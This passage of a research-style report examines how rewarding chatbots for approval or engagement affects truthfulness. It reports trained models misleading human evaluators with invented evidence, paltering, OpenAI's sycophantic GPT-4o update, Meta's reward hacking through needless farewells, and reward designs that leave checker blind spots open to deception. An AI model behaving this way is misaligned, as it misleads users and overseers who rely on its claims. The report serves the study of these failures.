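Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward, people misjudged the trained model's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. They had not become careless, since they used all the available time on questions and slightly more than before on programs.

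Wen and colleagues examined how the trained models persuaded people. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the original models' evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained models' included plausible statistics. The original models also sometimes argued for one answer and ended up supporting the other, whereas the trained models stayed consistent. The trained models' faulty programs were harder to read, so people relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. In each case, training had removed the mistakes that people normally notice and left the others.

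Another comparison shows that the reward was responsible. When the team trained models directly on whether answers were correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The main limitation is the short time allowed for checking, since people with an hour per passage would surely catch more errors. But a typical chatbot user, who asks because she doesn't know the answer, is unlikely to spend even three minutes checking it.

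### When claims stop depending on the facts

A liar needs to know the truth in order to contradict it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether training on user satisfaction produces something similar. They used a simulated shop, in which a shopper can see prices and asks a chatbot for a product with a particular feature, such as 5G. The researchers controlled what the chatbot's product information said about the cheapest item. It listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out. They then counted how often Llama-3-8B told the shopper that the item had the feature:

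| Chatbot's information | Before training on satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The claims in the third row are false, while those in the second are unsupported, though some could turn out to be true. Training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 when the information was missing and by about 16 when the feature was absent. In the exponential formula, that would correspond to a Δ/β of roughly 3, where Δ is now the extra satisfaction that a positive claim earns. About the same ratio raised the share of misleading posts from 2% to 29% in the newspaper example.

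To separate dishonesty from ignorance, Liang and colleagues also asked the model about each feature in a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability that it gave to the feature being present. They call this probability the model's belief, p, and compare it with y, which is 1 if the model tells the shopper that the feature is present and 0 if it denies it. Their "Bullshit Index" is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

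where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An honest model has a correlation near 1 and a consistent liar has one near −1, so both score close to 0. A score near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew, rather than confused about the products. But the multiple-choice probability is an imperfect measure of belief, and a model that said yes to nearly everything would also score close to 1. The index therefore can't distinguish indifference to the truth from a strong habit of giving good news, though shoppers would receive the same false claims either way.

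More than 80% of the trained model's answers got the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. The model also used more *paltering*, or misleading people with statements that are literally true, like the newspaper post that omitted "3 of 200". The team estimated how much each tactic reduced the value shoppers got from their purchases. The loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after training, and paltering overtook unverified claims as the most harmful tactic. These estimates are less certain than the counts in the table because a language model identified the tactics, and people agreed poorly with each other about the same labels. The effect was much smaller outside the shop. On two other sets of questions, each of the four tactics the team measured increased by less than 10%.

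### Does a friendly manner reduce accuracy by itself?

Approval can reward how a chatbot speaks as well as what it claims. If people prefer a warm manner, and warmth makes a model less accurate, then training on approval could cause errors even if nobody rewarded an error. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth makes a model less accurate. They trained models directly to be warm, without using approval or engagement as a reward, so their study can't show that rewarding either one makes a model warmer.

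The team took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. After training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

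Other descriptions of the results give larger numbers. In the paper's abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report increases of 10 to 30 percentage points. These are larger than the average for any of the four tasks and presumably describe the worst-affected models and conditions. In a University of Oxford press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warm chatbots are up to 30% less accurate, which treats percentage points as a percentage. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and loses 7.43 percentage points becomes about 9% less accurate.

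The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals. In relative terms, the paper reports that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. When users expressed both a false belief and an emotion, the gap in error rates was 12.1 points, compared with 6.8 when they expressed neither. More than half of the gap was therefore present when the user had given the model nothing to agree with, so sycophancy can't account for all of it. Sadness was especially harmful, widening the gap to 11.9 points even without a false belief.

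Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to check that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the effect. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. They gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

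The most informative control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The team trained three of the models on these, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So fine-tuning on these conversations did not necessarily cause errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. The team also instructed the original models to be warm, without further training. Accuracy fell in some cases, but by less than after warm fine-tuning, and less consistently across models and tasks.

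## What have companies reported from deployed chatbots?

Laboratory studies of how approval shapes a model have mostly used simulated users or small groups of paid participants. OpenAI and Meta can test a chatbot on millions of real people, and they have published three detailed accounts of models shaped by approval or engagement. None of these accounts includes figures on how often the chatbot told users something false, and they are more informative about which faults a company's own tests detect.

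### How a thumbs-up reward made ChatGPT more sycophantic

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

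OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights given to these signals determine which answers score best. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

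A new signal can have this effect even if nobody alters the old one. OpenAI's account gives no weights, but as an illustration, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.7 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2). If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. The flattering answer scores higher once user ratings exceed a third of the total, so a small adjustment near that point would change which answer training favours.

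Besides adding the thumbs ratings, the update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they made the model sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated concluded that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

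The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, and that it included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, and says this removed much of it. Instructions clearly affected the behaviour, but it could still have come from training, because new instructions can suppress a trained habit.

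### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop the update

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions. These covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, with some tests of sensitive subjects such as suicide. A sycophantic model can do well on all of these evaluations because it can still solve equations and refuse to help someone build a bomb. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance. Its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but its release process did not include a test for it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

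The company also ran an A/B test on a small share of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. These users liked the new model. But if people approve of flattery, it raises both the training reward and the test result, so the test would miss a flaw in the reward that it should have caught.

Before each release, OpenAI has expert testers on its staff chat with the new model, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them felt that this model was "slightly off", but the company released it on the strength of the favourable numbers. It now says this was the wrong decision.

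The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, the company had information about the sycophancy even though it had no measure of it.

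OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### How usage figures influenced the choice of model

The *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. It describes a second way user behaviour shaped the model. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the April update, and OpenAI narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested these on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. HH became the April update.

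This is selection on engagement, applied to whole models instead of drafts of a post. User behaviour therefore favoured sycophancy twice, first through the thumbs ratings in training and then through the choice among finished models. Removing the thumbs ratings from the training reward would still have left the pressure from choosing among models.

OpenAI's spokesperson defended paying attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is a fair reason to measure them, but people also return to things they have become dependent on. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not establish that heavy use caused harm, because lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, but it gives reason to doubt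 that daily use is a good measure of how well a chatbot serves people.

The sycophancy began before the April update. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, called HH, it went back to a March version called GG, which Altman implied in public comments was also too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

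Earlier training on users' preferences may help explain this. A *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which answer they preferred. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If this report is right, the model mostly learned from users' choices how to please them, which fits the laboratory finding that approval can rise while accuracy stays flat.

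Some users formed seriously false beliefs in long conversations with ChatGPT that spring and summer. It told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that a chatbot's agreement can do much worse than irritate users, but not how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how far the reward was responsible.

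### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' judgement and might let volunteers try some models before release. These commitments address the specific mistake OpenAI made in April, when it overruled a warning.

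OpenAI made a weaker promise in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It blamed a focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily instead. That objective can still reward misleading content, because a user who still believes a chatbot's false claim six months later can be a satisfied user.

Later models appear to be less sycophantic. OpenAI says that GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, gives sycophantic replies less than a third as often as earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. Some outside support comes from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, which found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. These tests concern agreement and mental health, and don't measure accuracy in ordinary conversations.

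OpenAI also disputes that friendliness has to make a chatbot sycophantic. A spokesperson told Axios in *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) that the two come from different behaviours in the model, which the company can train and test independently. Ibrahim and colleagues found higher error rates in warm models, but this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because the researchers did nothing to protect accuracy during training. A company could protect it, but would have to measure accuracy while adjusting the tone.

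OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman sent a "code red" memo calling for a surge of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). According to the *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted by ziyunli, the memo also referred to user signals like those behind GPT-4o.

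OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, officially because use had fallen. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. But company officials had also said in internal meetings that they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which relays another *Wall Street Journal* report. Many of the remaining users protested, which shows that a model can keep its users' approval while its developers consider it unsafe.

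### How Meta trained a chatbot to earn love reactions

Users of Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these reactions into a reward, using them as a proxy for user satisfaction. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. Users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Retention is also only an indirect measure of satisfaction.

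About one reply in a thousand receives a heart. To give the reward model enough examples, the team assembled a million conversations and raised the share with hearts to 10%. The reward model took the latest reply and up to ten turns of the conversation as input, and learned to predict whether that reply had received a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score closely tracked changes in the actual rate of hearts (a correlation of 0.95).

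The reward model predicted love reactions well, but it gave its highest scores to warm, emotional messages, many of them farewells. Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. People tended to give hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but they could be mistaken.

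The team then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had a reward for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3. Two of them also had the love reward, at a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

| | No love reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
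| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from just under 1% to almost 19%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats every reply as independent although one enthusiastic user may add many love reactions. The 28% gain is large enough that this extra uncertainty doesn't matter much.

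The training also made the chatbot less helpful. Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by 16% at the higher love weight. That percentage means little, because scores of this kind have no natural zero, but the score clearly fell, and it fell further as the love weight rose. They write in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

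At the strongest setting, the chatbot began to end conversations for no reason. It repeated "Bye!" to a user who was typing gibberish. In another example, a user greeted the love-trained chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. People often add a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data, and the model learned to say goodbye.

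Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the version with the higher weight on the love reward. But "bye" also became almost three times as common at the lower weight, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the love reward. For someone with a health problem, the missing questions could matter more than the extra goodbyes, because a chatbot that doesn't ask about symptoms has to answer without knowing them.

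Users responded much as the reward model had predicted. At the higher weight, the model's average score rose by about a third and real love reactions rose by 28%. In an A/B test on love reactions alone, the strongest version would have come first. The team found the problem because they also scored helpfulness and read the conversations. They recommend using the love reward model alongside separate checks, including one for factuality, but their published results don't include a factuality check.

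### How Meta tuned 15 versions of a chatbot for engagement

A second Meta project openly pursued engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people create AI characters and talk to them. The first seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed by April 2025. Meta wanted the characters to hold engaging, human-like conversations rather than act as all-knowing assistants.

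For each new version, the team gathered recent conversations, trained reward models on them, used the reward models to train the chatbot, and tested the result on users for a week. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. Their choices were cleaner data than users' reactions, but the annotators were still judging engagement.

Meta tracked two measures of engagement. *Breadth* is the share of days on which a user engaged, averaged over all users in the test. *Depth* is the total amount of engagement, such as messages sent, per user who engaged at all. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, from version 14 (V14), and 19.4% in depth, from V13. Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions released after launch improved both measures, but their detailed figures show that only six did. Breadth fell slightly in V8, and depth fell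 in V12.

These gains came from image generation on request as well as better conversation. V9 introduced this feature, and the team credits it with a 1.7% rise in breadth, nearly all of V9's 1.73% gain. The later, larger gains are harder to explain this way. They show that a company can raise engagement repeatedly with this method, although each test lasted only a week.

### What went wrong with V12

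The team compared each new version with its predecessor by having both answer the same prompts and counting how often a reward model scored the new answer higher. On prompts from real users, V12 won 70.7% of these comparisons, the highest rate of any version. When Meta released V12, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

On prompts from Meta's internal testers, V12 had won only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly but could not judge reliably. The overoptimisation curve seen in laboratory experiments had appeared in a commercial product. These reward models also went out of date quickly. On interactive chats collected after their training, they picked the annotators' preferred reply only 50% to 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

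Meta's remedy was to treat very high win rates as a warning, so the team decided that a new version should win less than 65% of comparisons, ideally about 60%. They write that V13 to V15 kept to this limit and that engagement recovered. But in their own table, V14 won 68.1% of comparisons on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 also exceeded the limit, winning 66.5%, and raised depth by 18.2%. Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70%. The limit is best read as a cautious rule of thumb based on one failure.

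Nie and colleagues also watch for a gap between a version's win rates on user prompts and on internal prompts, which separates the versions better. V12's win rate was 27 points higher on user prompts than on internal prompts. The gap was 11 points for V14 and 3 for V11. Only one version failed, so even this pattern could be a coincidence.

### Why Meta stopped short of rewarding user signals directly

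The team also trained models to predict how users would behave, including whether they would send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They judged these models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but did reward the final answer. The model therefore favoured long answers over questions that might have led to better ones.
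- Users often gave a thumbs-up as a conversation ended, when both sides were exchanging pleasantries. The model learned to value flattery, and Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a very different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others. The model could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation, without assessing the reply.
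- A user who was already happy tended to react well to whatever came next, so the model gave the latest reply credit for earlier ones.

The first two errors match what happened with love reactions, where follow-up questions became rarer and farewells more common. All four are errors in interpreting reactions, and correcting them would not show whether a reply was true.

Meta made limited use of two of the signals, continued conversation and thumbs-up, to help choose the examples for rejection fine-tuning. So user approval still influenced the chatbot, but through a weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning.

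### Did tuning for engagement cost the model knowledge?

Nie and colleagues compared V7 with Llama 3.1 70B, the model from which they built it, and gave scores for later versions separately. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | V7 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.7 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
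| Basic programming (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |

V7 had become worse at general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, with the largest declines in the last two. By V14, the chatbot was far more engaging. It had fully recovered in general knowledge and partly in science and mathematics, but had become even worse at programming. Tuning for engagement therefore did not steadily erode the model's knowledge. V7 preceded the public launch, so its losses may have come from training on casual chat in general.

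These tests also measure what a model can answer in an exam, not what it tells a user who hopes to hear something else. A chatbot whose claims no longer matched its apparent beliefs, like the one in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, could still score as well as before on general knowledge.

Nie and colleagues tracked many features of the chatbot's replies, including length, emojis, refusals and how often it broke a character's instructions, but their published results contain no dedicated measure of truthfulness in live chats. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8. The team counts this as an improvement, along with less preaching and more cooperation, but a chatbot that became more sycophantic and stopped contradicting its users would probably improve on all three.

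The omission is easier to defend here than it would be for ChatGPT, because nobody is misled when a fictional pirate boasts about his treasure. But people also talk to AI characters for companionship and support, and the team lists well-being among the product's purposes. In those conversations, a character can make claims about the real world, such as telling a lonely teenager that her friends secretly dislike her.

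### Which failures do companies detect?

Engagement training can fail in two different ways. The model may not raise engagement, as with V12, or it may raise engagement by making the answers worse. The cases differ in what it took to discover the problem:

| Version | Result in the live test | What went wrong | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's V12 | Depth fell by 2.9% | People engaged less | The live test itself |
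| Meta's strongest love-trained model | Love reactions rose by 28% | Needless goodbyes and less helpful answers | A separate helpfulness score and reading conversations |
| OpenAI's HH | Users preferred it and returned more often | Sycophancy | Testers' impressions, then public complaints |

Companies are well equipped to find failures that reduce engagement. The live test measures engagement directly, and a fall costs money, so somebody will investigate it. Meta, for example, diagnosed the failure in V12 and adjusted its method for the next version.

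A chatbot that raised engagement by being less accurate would still count as a success in the same test. Suppose the newspaper tries two new versions of its chatbot, and each brings 5% more readers back the next day (an illustrative figure). One explains the lead tests more clearly. The other tells worried readers that their water is safe, whether or not the utility has tested it. The newspaper couldn't tell from the return rate which version was misleading readers. Somebody would have to compare a sample of the answers with the utility's results.

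OpenAI noticed within days that the HH version of GPT-4o was sycophantic, because its flattery was so obvious that users mocked it in public. OpenAI then restored the earlier GG version, which was also sycophantic, and kept GPT-4o as the default model until August.

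## How can accuracy be written into the reward?

A company can check an agent's claims during training and adjust the reward accordingly, so that it doesn't have to depend on users to notice falsehoods. Developers have used such checks to make language models much more accurate on biographies, medical questions and other factual tasks. None of the systems described below also rewarded clicks, so their results don't show how accurate an agent would be if it were rewarded for engagement too. That would depend on how the reward combined accuracy with engagement and on which falsehoods the check could detect.

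### Sum, constraint or gate

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

reward = engagement + λ × accuracy

Accuracy is 1 for a post that passes the check and 0 for one that fails, and λ is the number of clicks that passing adds to a post's score. Suppose again that an accurate post about the lead tests draws 20 clicks per thousand views and a misleading one draws 50, and that the newspaper sets λ at 60 clicks. (The numbers here and in the next section are illustrative.) The accurate post scores 80 and the misleading one 50. But a misleading post that draws 90 clicks would still outscore the accurate one. Raising λ only increases the number of clicks a misleading post needs to outscore an accurate one, unless there is a limit on how many clicks a post can earn. Facebook had a similar problem when it halved the scores of harmful posts, because the most engaging ones still reached the top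 of the feed.

A *gate* pays the agent for engagement only if every claim passes the check. A post that fails earns nothing, however many people click on it:

| Reward | Accurate post, 20 clicks | Misleading post, 50 clicks | Misleading post, 90 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks alone | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 60 | 80 | 50 | 90 |
| Gate | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Under the gate, an article with one wrong date earns as little as a complete invention, so the agent gets no credit for cutting its errors from ten to one. The agent can also raise its reward by making fewer claims, because texts with more claims are more likely to fail. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, about 60% of posts with ten claims pass, but only about 36% of posts with 20 claims do.

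A *constraint* limits the share of misleading posts across everything the agent writes. The newspaper might maximise clicks while keeping that share to at most 1%. No number of extra clicks can justify exceeding the limit, but training will push the agent right up to it, with the misleading posts that attract the most clicks.

Developers can enforce a constraint by adjusting λ during training, raising it whenever the agent exceeds the limit. The exponential formula for a trained policy shows why this is safer than a fixed λ. A penalty of λ on misleading posts reduces their advantage from Δ to Δ − λ. If 2% of posts are misleading at the start and Δ/β = 3, a penalty of 3.7β reduces the share to 1%. If a frightening news story then raises Δ/β to 5, the share rises to 7% under the same penalty. With the constraint, the penalty would rise to 5.7β and the share would stay at 1%.

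### What happens when the checker misses some falsehoods

A sum, a constraint and a gate all need a checker to tell accurate posts from misleading ones, and no checker does this perfectly. Suppose that 2% of posts are misleading before training, that Δ/β = 3, and that the newspaper subtracts 6β, twice the advantage Δ, from the reward of any post its checker catches. The checker catches 80% of the misleading kinds of post, such as those with wrong numbers, and always misses the other 20%, such as those that leave out a crucial fact.

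Before training, then, 1.6% of posts are misleading in a way the checker can detect and 0.4% in a way it can't. Training multiplies the odds of the detectable kind, relative to accurate posts, by exp(3 − 6), or 0.05. It multiplies the odds of the undetectable kind by exp(3), or 20:

| Kind of post | Before training | Trained on clicks alone | Trained on clicks with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
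| Accurate | 98% | 70.9% | 92.4% |
| Misleading, checker catches it | 1.6% | 23.3% | 0.08% |
| Misleading, checker misses it | 0.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| All misleading posts | 2% | 29% | 7.6% |

The checker is clearly worth having, because it cuts the misleading share from 29% to about 7.6%. But about 99% of the remaining misleading posts are of the kind it misses. That kind is more common than it would have been without the checker, because the reward now favours it over the kind the checker catches, and it fills the room left by the posts that the penalty suppressed.

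Misleading posts had almost quadrupled since training began, but if the newspaper used the same checker to judge the result, it would find that flagged posts had fallen by 95%.

Raising the newspaper's penalty would hardly help, since even an infinite penalty would leave the share at 7.6%. Widening the checker's coverage would help much more, since catching 95% of the misleading kinds would bring the share down to 2.1%.

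The damage also depends on the checker making the same mistakes every time. Random mistakes would do little harm because no kind of falsehood would reliably escape detection. If the checker had an 80% chance of catching each misleading post, whatever its kind, the average penalty would be 4.8β and the misleading share would fall to 0.3%.

### How software checks claims

A factuality reward for a long text usually takes four steps to compute:

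1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Search for evidence about each claim, in a reference work or on the web.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Combine the judgements into one score, usually the share of claims that have support.

The accurate post about the water tests contains three claims: the utility tested 200 homes, three had lead above the limit, and all three were on one street. The utility's report supports all of them, so the post scores 100%. Calculating this percentage, the last step, hides a trade-off like the one in a weighted sum, because true claims can offset a false one. An answer with 19 true claims and one false one scores 95%, even if the false claim is that a dangerous medicine is safe.

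Tian, Mitchell and colleagues note in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one short biography, which is too slow for people to score training examples in large numbers. The team automated the work with an existing program, FactScore, using GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and a smaller model to judge whether Wikipedia supported each one.

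The team had a Llama model write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. In every pair of responses to the same prompt, they marked the one with the higher share of supported claims as preferred. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model.

The trained Llama 2 made fewer mistakes and included more correct facts than a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. In biographies, correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1 on average and incorrect ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. In medical answers, correct claims rose from 11.8 to 12.5 and incorrect ones fell from 6.8 to 3.5.

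Tian and colleagues used FactScore both for training and to measure these results, so they also asked people to check answers from an earlier Llama model. For biographies, the human checkers found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as FactScore showed. For medical answers, they found a gain of 18 percentage points, which FactScore overstated as 27.

The subjects all had Wikipedia pages, which made checking unusually easy. *Mask-DPO* (2025), which refines this kind of preference training, reports much lower FactScores on its own test data, 25.6% for its method and 22.7% for the 2023 method.

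For subjects without a good reference work, Tian and colleagues tried scoring claims by the model's own confidence. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from the model, and scored the claim by the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. This also reduced errors in biographies, but Llama 2 trained this way gave slightly fewer correct facts than the fine-tuned version. The method also gives a high score to a popular misconception if the model repeats it consistently.

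Training for factuality also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 judged the factuality-trained model less conversational than the fine-tuned one in 78% of 40 comparisons using the earlier Llama and 66% of 32 using Llama 2. If users prefer a conversational style, a reward that also included their approval would discourage this change.

### Using the case file as evidence

A doctor or lawyer needs an answer that fits the documents of a particular case, which can't be checked against an encyclopedia. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and to answer bar exam questions using legal texts. Their reward is a weighted sum of three scores, each between 0 and 1. The scores for correct format and answer each have a weight of 1, and the score for *grounding*, which measures whether the evidence supports the model's reasoning,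 has a weight of 2.

To score grounding, a separate model compares the reasoning with one section of the record at a time, such as the physical examination or an imaging report. Checking sections separately keeps the rest of a long record from obscuring the relevant passage. For each section, the model estimates the probability that the section supports the reasoning and subtracts the probability that it contradicts the reasoning. The program keeps the score furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.

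On 1,000 new heart cases, a small Llama model's F1 score for its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. F1 penalises both wrong and missed diagnoses. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the record rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. On the bar exam, the evidence supported 67.6% of a larger Llama model's correct answers, up from 32.8%.

The improvement in diagnosis is the stronger result, because the judge that checked whether diagnoses were correct was not the one used in training. The grounding results rely on the same scoring method as the reward, and that method can overlook conflicting evidence. If one section supports the reasoning with a score of 0.7 and another contradicts it with a score of −0.6, the program keeps the 0.7 and ignores the contradiction.

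Under these weights, a wrong diagnosis with perfectly supported reasoning also earns more (1 + 0 + 2 = 3 points) than a correct one whose reasoning the record flatly contradicts (1 + 1 + 0 = 2 points). That may be sensible in medicine, where a doctor can't rely on lucky guesses, but it shows that developers decide which failures to tolerate when they choose the weights. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses a simpler reward, which adds the correctness of the final answer to the average factuality of the reasoning steps.

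### Why rewarding precision alone is not enough

*Precision* is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. An answer that makes one claim and an answer that makes 50 both have perfect precision if every claim is correct, but the first is much easier to produce. A model can therefore improve its score by saying less.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this when they fine-tuned a Llama model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. They then designed a reward for RL with three terms:

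reward = F/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the total number of claims and F is the number that web searches support. The first term measures precision. The second rewards detail, but each additional fact adds less than the one before. For the third, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model, mainly to check that the answer is relevant and helpful. The reward also includes a small gate that gives −1 to any answer in the wrong format, whatever it contains.

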